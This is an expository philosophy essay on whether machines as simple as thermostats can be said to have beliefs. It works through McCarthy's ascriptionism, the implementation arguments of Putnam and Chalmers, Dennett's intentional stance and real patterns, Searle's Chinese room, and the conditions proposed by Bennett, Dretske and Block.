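Some critics object that "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" isn't a natural state. Chalmers doubted that anyone could make this objection precise enough, and made a different one. To implement an automaton, an object must move from A to B however it came to be in A, not only in the circumstances that occurred. If someone had heated the rock at 12:03, it might have gone into a state that Putnam's grouping didn't cover. An implementation must also follow the rules for states that the automaton never reached. If the rules say that C leads to D, the rock must have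 a state that would lead to D, even though it spent all seven minutes in A and B.

Chalmers then repaired Putnam's argument by adding a clock, which goes through a fixed series of states whatever happens, and a dial, which stays where someone sets it. With the dial at 1, the clock's states stand for the sequence that starts from A; with the dial at 2, they stand for the sequence that starts from C, and so on. An object with both parts meets both requirements for every automaton without inputs. Chalmers concluded that such automata have too little structure to describe a mind, because each state can lead to only one other.

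The clock and dial ignore inputs, so they can't implement an automaton that responds differently to different inputs. But Chalmers found another way to satisfy the definition, by adding a memory that records every input. If an object already gives the right outputs, this memory and a dial are enough to implement every automaton that gives those outputs. For example, a device that always outputs 0 would, with these additions, implement a program that tests whether a number is prime and outputs 0 whatever the answer. Chalmers found this counterintuitive, so he proposed describing minds by automata whose states have several parts, each corresponding to a separate region of the object and able to vary independently. Very few objects have the right structure for a complicated automaton of this kind.

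Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replied by arguing for a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited time every open physical system goes through the same series of states as an automaton running a program on one occasion. This is a problem for anyone who thinks what a system actually does is enough to give it a mind. It is less of a problem for McCarthy, because a belief predicate is supposed to help an observer work out what a machine would do in other circumstances.

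### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a related objection to Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. Suppose we learn that some relation puts three things in order, without learning which relation or which things. This tells us only that there are at least three things, because we can put any three in order by making a list. In general, if a structure has n members, we can pair them with any n objects and copy the relations onto those objects. A purely structural description therefore fits any large enough collection.

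The same objection applies to B if we require only that some relation between a machine's states match the logical relations between sentences. Any device with three states would pass this test for the thermostat's three sentences, because the observer could pair the states with those sentences in any order, or with three other sentences.

### What β excludes

β asks for more than structure. Putnam, Chalmers and Newman don't discuss it, so what follows applies their arguments to a definition they didn't have in view. McCarthy's criteria of consistency, obvious consequences and economy are mostly structural, and an observer can usually satisfy them equally well after exchanging sentences. His criteria about observations, actions and assertions bring in the world. The sentences of L also have meanings before anyone pairs them with states, so "The room is too cold" is already about a room.

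The rock fails these tests. Its supposed beliefs about the room explain nothing it does, and they don't depend on the room's temperature. The grouping also has to list the rock's states minute by minute, so it is as long as the series of beliefs it is used to read off, and it predicts nothing after 12:07. The device that always outputs 0 is a harder case because its memory does respond to inputs. An observer might say that after receiving 91 it comes to believe that 91 = 7 × 13, but it would output 0 whatever it believed about 91. The account is simpler without the belief, unless the observer insists on treating every change in the device's memory as a change in belief.

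Requiring beliefs to explain actions doesn't exclude every trivial ascription. Dennett imagined ascribing to a lectern the belief that it is at the centre of the civilised world and the desire, above all, to stay there, which would make staying put rational. He rejected the ascription because we already knew the lectern would do nothing and had chosen its beliefs and desires to fit.

McGregor and colleagues proved a similar result for systems that respond to inputs. For every such system that is deterministic, some combination of beliefs and a goal makes its actual behaviour the only optimal one. For the thermostat, the observer can ascribe the belief that success will become impossible unless it calls for heat at 69 °F or below, turns the heat off at 71 °F or above and otherwise does nothing. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such explanations of real systems are rarely if ever useful,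 but their theory doesn't rank one ascription above another.

If we only count beliefs, McCarthy's rule of economy wrongly favours the new ascription, which has one belief that never changes, over the original predicate, which has three possible beliefs that come and go. The better objection comes from his criterion that changes inside the machine should count as changes in belief where this is reasonable, because under the new ascription the thermostat changes state while its belief stays the same. The new belief also needs rewriting for a thermostat set to 65 °F, whereas "The room is too cold" works at any setting. β can therefore exclude the new ascription only if the observer gives these considerations more weight than the number of beliefs, and McCarthy assigned no weights to his criteria.

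### A thermostat with more connections

Dennett allowed that two rival interpretations of a person might work about equally well, and better than any others. He thought it would then be an objective fact that both worked. But he considered radically different interpretations of human beings a negligible problem in practice, and thought McCarthy's cryptogram analogy illustrated this well.

He explained why by starting with a simple thermostat. Nothing inside it is specifically about heat. The same mechanism could control the water in a tank if attached to a float and a valve, or the speed of a train if attached to different parts. An observer looking only at the inside can say only that it believes something is too F or too G, and that if it wants more F it should do K.

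Dennett then imagined giving the thermostat more connections to the world. It gets an eye that can recognise people huddling and shivering, an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses the boiler's fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. If someone connected this device to a water tank, most of what it sees, hears and knows would no longer fit, and its state would change in response.

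Each new connection makes it harder to find another interpretation of the device, just as more text makes it harder to find another solution to a cryptogram. An observer who still wants to swap "hot" and "cold" must now say that the device takes shivering as a sign of heat, expects Winnipeg to be hot in December and buys fuel to cool the house. Dennett thought that adding connections would leave fewer and fewer possible interpretations, though in principle never only one. Eventually, he thought, nobody would be able to think of anything else that the device could control without a change in its internal organisation.

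## Whether such ascription is principled

Even if only one sensible set of beliefs fits Dennett's elaborate thermostat, a sceptic can say that we merely talk as if it had them, and that such talk follows no principle. Whether she is right depends on what "principled" means, and an ascription of belief might meet at least four different standards.

- Agreement: people who are competent at ascribing beliefs ascribe the same ones.
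- Explanatory gain: the beliefs explain or predict something that a description of the mechanism doesn't.
- Error: the system can get things wrong.
- Independence: the system has the beliefs whether or not anyone interprets it.

A simple thermostat meets the standard of agreement, since an electrician and a child would choose the same obvious table. It also meets the standard of error, because a nearby candle can make it misread the room's temperature. It does badly on explanatory gain, and philosophers disagree about independence. Agreement counts for little by itself. Two astrologers who learned from the same book will agree about a client's future, but that doesn't make their predictions more accurate.

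### Searle's objection

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, quoted McCarthy's remark that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle's main target was strong AI, his term for the claim that a computer running the right program literally has a mind. His argument against ascribing beliefs to thermostats takes up only a few paragraphs and has five steps.

1. A science of the mind must be able to distinguish systems that have minds from systems that don't.
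2. This distinction must be intrinsic to the systems. If it were in the eye of the beholder, anyone could treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds.
3. Real beliefs have propositional content, a direction of fit and conditions of satisfaction. They can also be strong or weak, anxious or secure, and rational or superstitious.
4. The thermostat has nothing like this.
5. If it did have beliefs in the same sense as people, so would most of the other machines in the room, such as the telephone and the light switch. Mind would be everywhere, and the theory couldn't explain what distinguishes a mind from a thermostat or a liver.

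Beliefs and desires differ in their direction of fit, since a belief is supposed to match the world, whereas a desire is for the world to match it. A belief's conditions of satisfaction are what must be the case for it to be true.

Searle said he would not argue against McCarthy's view. He asserted that the study of the mind starts from facts such as that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't, and that any theory denying this is false. This is a reasonable way to test a theory if everyone accepts the facts, but McCarthy didn't accept that thermostats have no beliefs.

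The thermostat also does better on step 3 than Searle allowed. "The room is too cold" has propositional content and is true under definite conditions, and the thermostat's state is supposed to match the room. A simple thermostat has no strong or weak beliefs, but a controller that assigns a probability of 0.8 to the room being cold has something similar. Neither has anxious or superstitious beliefs, but a dog may never have had a superstitious belief either, and Searle thought it natural to ascribe mental states to dogs.

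Searle could reply that the content belongs to us, because we chose the sentence. He thought that people say a door "knows" when to open because tools extend human purposes, and that such remarks are metaphors. The dispute is therefore about step 2. In Searle's terms, the thermostat lacks intrinsic intentionality, which is aboutness that a state has whether or not an observer interprets it.

The hurricane example is a good reason to deny that people can ascribe minds as they please. But a property can depend on something outside the object without being up to anyone's choice. An amount of chocolate that is harmless to a person can poison a dog, so whether it is poisonous depends on who eats it, but nobody can make it poisonous by deciding to treat it that way. Belief might similarly depend on how well an interpretation works, and Searle needs a further reason to rule this out.

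### The man in the room

The main argument of Searle's article is a thought experiment now known as the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rule book that tells him which symbols to hand out in response to which others. Unknown to him, the symbols that come in are stories and questions about them. One story is about a customer who gets a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. When asked in Chinese whether the customer ate the hamburger, the man hands out symbols that mean "no". His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand them. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

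Some researchers replied that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

McCarthy disagreed with Searle about the Chinese room. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, he called the man in the room Mr. Hyde and the process the man carries out Dr. Jekyll. Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but McCarthy held that Jekyll does, if certain other conditions for understanding are met. In *Themes from John Searle*, McCarthy (1987) compared the man to an interpreter, a program that carries out another program's instructions one at a time. A chess program can be ahead in a game even though the interpreter isn't ahead in anything. McCarthy thought that rules good enough for any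 intelligent conversation would have to simulate most of a human personality. He suggested that if people could easily memorise such rules, we might have everyday words for the two personalities in one body.

Searle's response to this kind of view was that a Chinese subsystem in the man would know only that one meaningless squiggle follows another, and nothing about hamburgers. That is certainly true of Hyde, but Searle and McCarthy disagree about whether it is true of Jekyll. Searle's argument is also about understanding, which McCarthy didn't claim for thermostats. Even if nobody in the room understands Chinese, that would show that thermostats lack beliefs only if belief requires understanding.

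### Weak beliefs and genuine ones

McCarthy thought Searle's fear of finding minds everywhere rested on a misunderstanding. In the sentence Searle quoted from *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy goes on to say that having beliefs seems to be characteristic of most machines *capable of solving problems*, which leaves out the telephone and the light switch. In his reply to Searle, he said that we can usefully ascribe beliefs only to systems about which someone's knowledge is best expressed that way, and that thermostats are "sometimes such systems". The child with the candle, for example, may need to think about what the thermostat believes, while a heating engineer doesn't. McCarthy's reply excludes telephones, but it makes the usefulness of ascribing a belief depend on what an observer knows, and Searle wanted a standard independent of the observer's knowledge.

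McCarthy also repeated his comparison with the numbers 0 and 1, and added in 1987 that excluding the simple cases would require arbitrary and ugly rules. He argued that the simple thermostat is continuous with a controller for a whole house. One might warn a child that if she carries Grandpa's pipe into her room, the controller will think he is there and heat it to his liking. We could build a series of devices between the two, and no single addition would obviously introduce belief. But this doesn't show that the thermostat has beliefs, because we can also build a heap from one grain of sand without any single addition obviously making it a heap, and one grain isn't a heap.

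Another way to answer Searle is to make a weaker claim. Because Searle objected so vigorously, McCarthy introduced the term "weak mental qualities" in 1987 for properties of a machine's or organism's internal state that correlate with its behaviour in some of the ways a person's genuine mental qualities correlate with that person's behaviour. A system can have a few weak beliefs and goals and little else. McCarthy suspected that even people don't have a fixed set of mental qualities from birth. For example, babies learn to say no at about the age of two, which seems to require thinking of a proposal as something one can accept or reject.

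If all thermostat beliefs are weak, Searle can agree that thermostats have them, since he objected only to the claim that they have beliefs in the same sense as people. But he would still want to know what makes a belief genuine. At the end of his note, McCarthy admitted that the distinction between weak and genuine mental qualities wasn't clear to him. He may have meant that he couldn't say where the distinction lies, or that he doubted there was one. Either way, he hadn't provided what Searle asked for in step 1.

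### Ascriptionism

McCarthy had already explained why he wasn't looking for such a line. He held a view he called ascriptionism, that things have beliefs and other mental properties "only in the sense that they can usefully be ascribed them". On this view, we should treat belief as something people and programs ascribe to understand behaviour, not as an intrinsic property. McCarthy recommended studying how beliefs relate to wants and intentions in common situations, and considered much of the search for the concept's limits "useless pedantry".

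McCarthy thought these limits were unstable even for a single person. We could probably create situations in which a child's decision to ascribe a belief depends on a recent event that the child would later agree was irrelevant. He therefore thought the important cases were those in which almost everyone agrees, such as Fido thinking that the bone is in the child's left hand.

By that standard, the thermostat is a poor example, since there is almost no agreement about whether it has beliefs. McCarthy could answer that he chose it because it is easy to formalise, as mathematicians choose small numbers to illustrate a rule. That justifies using the thermostat in a theory of belief, but it doesn't show that the thermostat is a central case of belief.

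Ascriptionism also leaves open who must find the ascription useful. McCarthy (1983) argued that we would lose the benefit of our intuitive psychology if we first demanded a yes-or-no answer on whether a machine has a mind. This gives an observer a good reason to ascribe a belief, but it doesn't establish whether another observer who has no use for the ascription would be wrong to withhold it.

### The engineer and the Martian

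Dennett held that belief is perfectly objective but can be discerned only by someone who adopts a certain strategy of prediction. He distinguished three strategies of prediction, which he called stances.

- From the physical stance, we predict what something will do from its physical make-up and the laws of nature. To know what an alarm clock will do when someone fills it with liquid helium, we have to use this stance.
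- From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed. Anyone can tell from the dial when the clock will ring, without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery.
- From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. A chess computer won't take your knight if it knows that doing so would lose its rook.

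For Dennett, a believer is just anything whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts. One objection is that whether something has beliefs then depends on who is predicting it. An engineer can predict a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it, so the thermostat might be a believer for its owner but not for the engineer. Robert Nozick raised a version of this objection about people, which is the source of Dennett's Martians, who can predict a stockbroker from physics alone. If they could predict us without ascribing beliefs to us, would we have no beliefs from their point of view?

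Dennett replied that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but whether it works is an objective fact. He imagined a prediction contest between a Martian and a person from Earth, who both overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone. She tells her husband to pick up some wine, since he is bringing his boss home within the hour. The person predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but has to calculate details such as how the car will avoid a collision by slowing down at a junction five miles away. Unless he also uses the intentional stance, he can't explain how his opponent did so well with so little information.

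This suggests that beliefs help explain something the Martian's physics leaves out, which is that the car would have arrived by many different routes and in many different traffic conditions. The argument gives little support for ascribing beliefs to a simple thermostat, because an engineer can know what it would do at any temperature without considering its beliefs.

### Noisy bars

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, made the notion of an objective pattern more precise. He used a program to print six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. In every row the program alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, to form five black squares, and it added random noise. The squares are almost perfect in one picture, 25% of the pattern is noise in two, and the squares have disappeared in another.

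Sending any of these pictures dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for the colour of each dot. A clean picture takes fewer bits if one describes the squares and lists the few dots that don't fit. By Dennett's test, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

Information theory shows how much a description can save. Suppose that each dot has a probability n of being the wrong colour. A code that lists the errors efficiently needs on average about

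900 × [−n log₂ n − (1 − n) log₂(1 − n)]

bits, plus a few to describe the squares.

| Chance that a dot is wrong | Wrong dots on average | Bits needed for the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 73 |
| 10% | 90 | 422 |
| 25% | 225 | 730 |
| 50% | 450 | 900 |

At 25%, the squares still save about 170 bits, minus the bits needed to describe them. At 50%, they save nothing, and mentioning them makes the message slightly longer. These savings don't depend on who looks at the picture. The same dots written out as numbers might look like nonsense to us, but the shorter description would still exist.

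Dennett's next example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell counts how many of its eight neighbours are on. If there are two, it stays as it is; if there are three, it is on next; otherwise it is off. Anyone can predict the grid perfectly from this rule, as the Martians predict us. But the cells can in principle be arranged into a computer that plays chess, which by one estimate would take about 10¹³ cells. An observer who realises what it is can predict its next move by looking for a good one, instead of following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. She will sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray cells may break the machine. Dennett thought that beliefs save us a comparable amount of work in predicting people.

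Compressibility alone doesn't show that a pattern consists of beliefs, since nobody thinks that the black squares believe anything. It doesn't give us a reason to ascribe beliefs to the thermostat either. An observer could record the room's temperature and whether the thermostat was calling for heat every minute for a week. The rule that it starts calling at 69 °F and stops at 71 °F would make the record of calls much shorter, but adding that it believes the room is too cold wouldn't shorten the record any further. So the thermostat's behaviour has a real pattern, but we can describe it just as briefly from the design stance.

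### How much is left to the observer

Some critics thought Dennett had turned beliefs into useful fictions. He had compared them to centres of gravity, which are points defined by calculation and not parts of an object. Peter Smith objected that centres of gravity are strictly fictions, while Fred Dretske insisted they are real. Dennett replied by inventing another abstract point, the centre of the smallest sphere that would contain every sock he had ever lost. It is as well defined as a centre of gravity but has no use in science. He thought abstract objects should be judged by whether they help us describe real forces and patterns, and he left it to others to decide whether to call his view realism.

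On Dennett's reading, the philosopher Richard Rorty might say that the success of belief talk is an illusion that its users maintain by encouraging each other. Astrology is popular for the same reason. Dennett answered that people can make money by betting on predictions based on beliefs, whereas nobody has got rich from astrological patterns except by selling them. This shows why explanatory gain is a better standard than agreement.

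Dennett did leave observers one choice, which pattern to rely on. Suppose Jones bets on a simple pattern with many exceptions, and Brown on a complicated one with few. Both can make money, and Jones may make more because he can place bets faster. Dennett thought that two interpretations of one person could also both succeed for years and still disagree about an important decision. Each observer would treat her own failed predictions as noise, and there might be no further fact about which interpretation gave the person's real beliefs. Dennett's view therefore meets the standard of independence for patterns but not always for individual beliefs, which Searle could fairly say is less than he asked for.

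Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, raised a different problem, about error. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives two cents too little change for a quarter, an observer who assumes that he is perfectly rational has to say that he thinks quarters are worth 23 cents or that he wants to cheat. Stich pointed out that our first thought is that he isn't very good at sums. Dennett allowed observers to start from perfect rationality and then revise downwards, but how far to revise depends on what boys of that age find difficult, which we can't learn from a theory of rationality. McCarthy has less trouble here, because he required a system to believe only enough of the obvious consequences of its beliefs, and he tolerated some contradictions.

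Dennett's account may also count too many things as believers. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (beim Graben, 2018) describes an experiment in which physicists floated tiny nickel spheres on water and applied an alternating magnetic field. The spheres formed snakes that pumped water from both ends. When a plastic bead got into a snake, it blocked the flow at one end and became a sort of head. The snake then swam around, picking up loose spheres and getting faster as it grew. Observers found it hard not to see a hungry predator, although established physics fully explains the snake's behaviour. Beim Graben concluded that being predictable from the intentional stance is necessary for being a believer but not sufficient.

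The example threatens Dennett less if we ask what the snake's beliefs would help anyone predict. It swims erratically, and we can predict as much from "it will pick up the spheres it meets" as from "it is hungry". Nothing it does seems to count as a mistake, either. We could say that it mistook the plastic bead for food, but the bead made it swim, so we could equally say that it was looking for a head.

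### Bennett's unity condition

Bennett agreed with much of Dennett's account but wanted to exclude thermostats. His unity condition extends the rule he used for animals' beliefs about food and leopards. Under this condition, we may explain behaviour by any beliefs or desires only if doing so unites cases that have nothing else in common. An animal that gets food in many different ways meets the condition. A thermostat always responds to one kind of input with one kind of output, so a single mechanism explains all its behaviour. Bennett granted that it has the bare structure of a goal-directed agent but thought it too simple to count as one.

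Things can meet the condition to different degrees, and it doesn't matter whether they are artefacts. Dogs meet it, and so, probably, does the controller that recognises Grandpa by his face or his pipe and adjusts both the heating and the blinds. The simple thermostat and the magnetic snake do not.

McCarthy could reply that "It believes the room is too cold" can describe both thermostats with metal strips and thermostats with memory chips, which have little in common physically. But "Its sensor reads below the setting" can also describe both, so we still don't need to ascribe beliefs to capture what they have in common.

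Bennett also explained how an animal that meets his condition can be wrong. Suppose an animal that snaps at flies also snaps at a piece of bark blown past by the wind. It may have mistaken the bark for a fly, or it may just have wanted something small and dark. If it catches flies in several other ways but passes up every other chance to eat bark, the first interpretation is better. We can choose between the two without the facts about the animal's evolution that Dennett thought we needed.

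Bennett also used evolution and learning to justify predictions of new behaviour. An observer who has never seen an animal dig may predict that it will dig for food, but she needs grounds for expecting it to go on getting food in new ways. Bennett accepted two such grounds. The animal may have inherited mechanisms that got its ancestors food, or it may have learned for itself what works.

### Dretske's requirement of learning

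Dretske set a stricter condition in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). He argued that an inner state's meaning explains what a system does only if the system has learned to use that state because of what it indicates. Suppose a young jay eats an orange and black butterfly, is sick, and avoids such butterflies afterwards. Seeing the markings now causes it to turn away because it was sick after eating a butterfly with those markings. If it later avoids a harmless butterfly with the same markings, it has made a mistake.

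A thermostat's metal strip also indicates the temperature, since it bends as the temperature changes. An engineer connected the strip to the switch for that reason, but the thermostat has learned nothing. Dretske's requirement therefore excludes it, along with wholly instinctive behaviour. The requirement admits animals that learn, and perhaps machines that do, though one would have to show that learning gave the relevant state its role.

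Dretske's requirement has an odd consequence for copies. A thermostat that starts with random connections and keeps whichever ones bring the room to 70 °F might meet it. If a factory copies that thermostat's final settings into a thousand new ones, the copies would not meet it, because they haven't learned anything, although they behave exactly like the original. An observer using B(s,p) would give the original and the copies the same table, because they have the same states and do the same job. Dretske could say that she is predicting what they do, whereas he was explaining how they came to do it.

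### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described a machine that does well on almost any behavioural test. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation that could take place within a fixed time, such as an hour. Each time someone types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. Block thought that the machine had the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence in its answers was the programmers'. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on what it does.

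In 1956, McCarthy and Claude Shannon had already pointed out that a machine could pass Turing's test without thinking in the usual sense, by looking up all its responses in a suitable dictionary. This problem affects Dennett's view more. Stich recounts Dennett's example of two robots, Ruth and Sally, whose programs work differently but give the same outputs. The lookup machine is an extreme version of Sally. Dennett ascribed the same beliefs to both robots because their actions are equally predictable.

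Nobody could build Block's machine. If a person could make any of 1,000 remarks on each of 20 turns, the machine would need about 10⁶⁰ replies for the last turn alone, and the Earth has only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Dennett can therefore say that any real system with such abilities must work in some way that needs less storage. But Block's claim was about what intelligence requires, so the machine is a counterexample even if it could never exist.

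Block's limit, applied to belief, excludes systems that look up all their answers and admits those that work them out in the right way, whatever they are made of. We can't exclude every use of a lookup table, because a woman who has memorised that 7 × 8 = 56 believes it. It is unclear whether the limit excludes the simple thermostat, since its whole repertoire is a table with three rows.

Nothing in the lookup machine connects one answer about Waterloo with another. Suppose it says Wellington won the battle, and a programmer changes that reply to "Napoleon" in one conversation. If anyone asks the question in different words, or asks about the weather first, the machine still says "Wellington", so the programmer would have to find and rewrite every such reply. A person who changed her mind about the battle would change her answer in all these conversations, and would probably revise what she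 says about Napoleon's exile too. An observer can ascribe the belief about Wellington to both the person and the machine, and it will predict their answers equally well until someone alters the memory.
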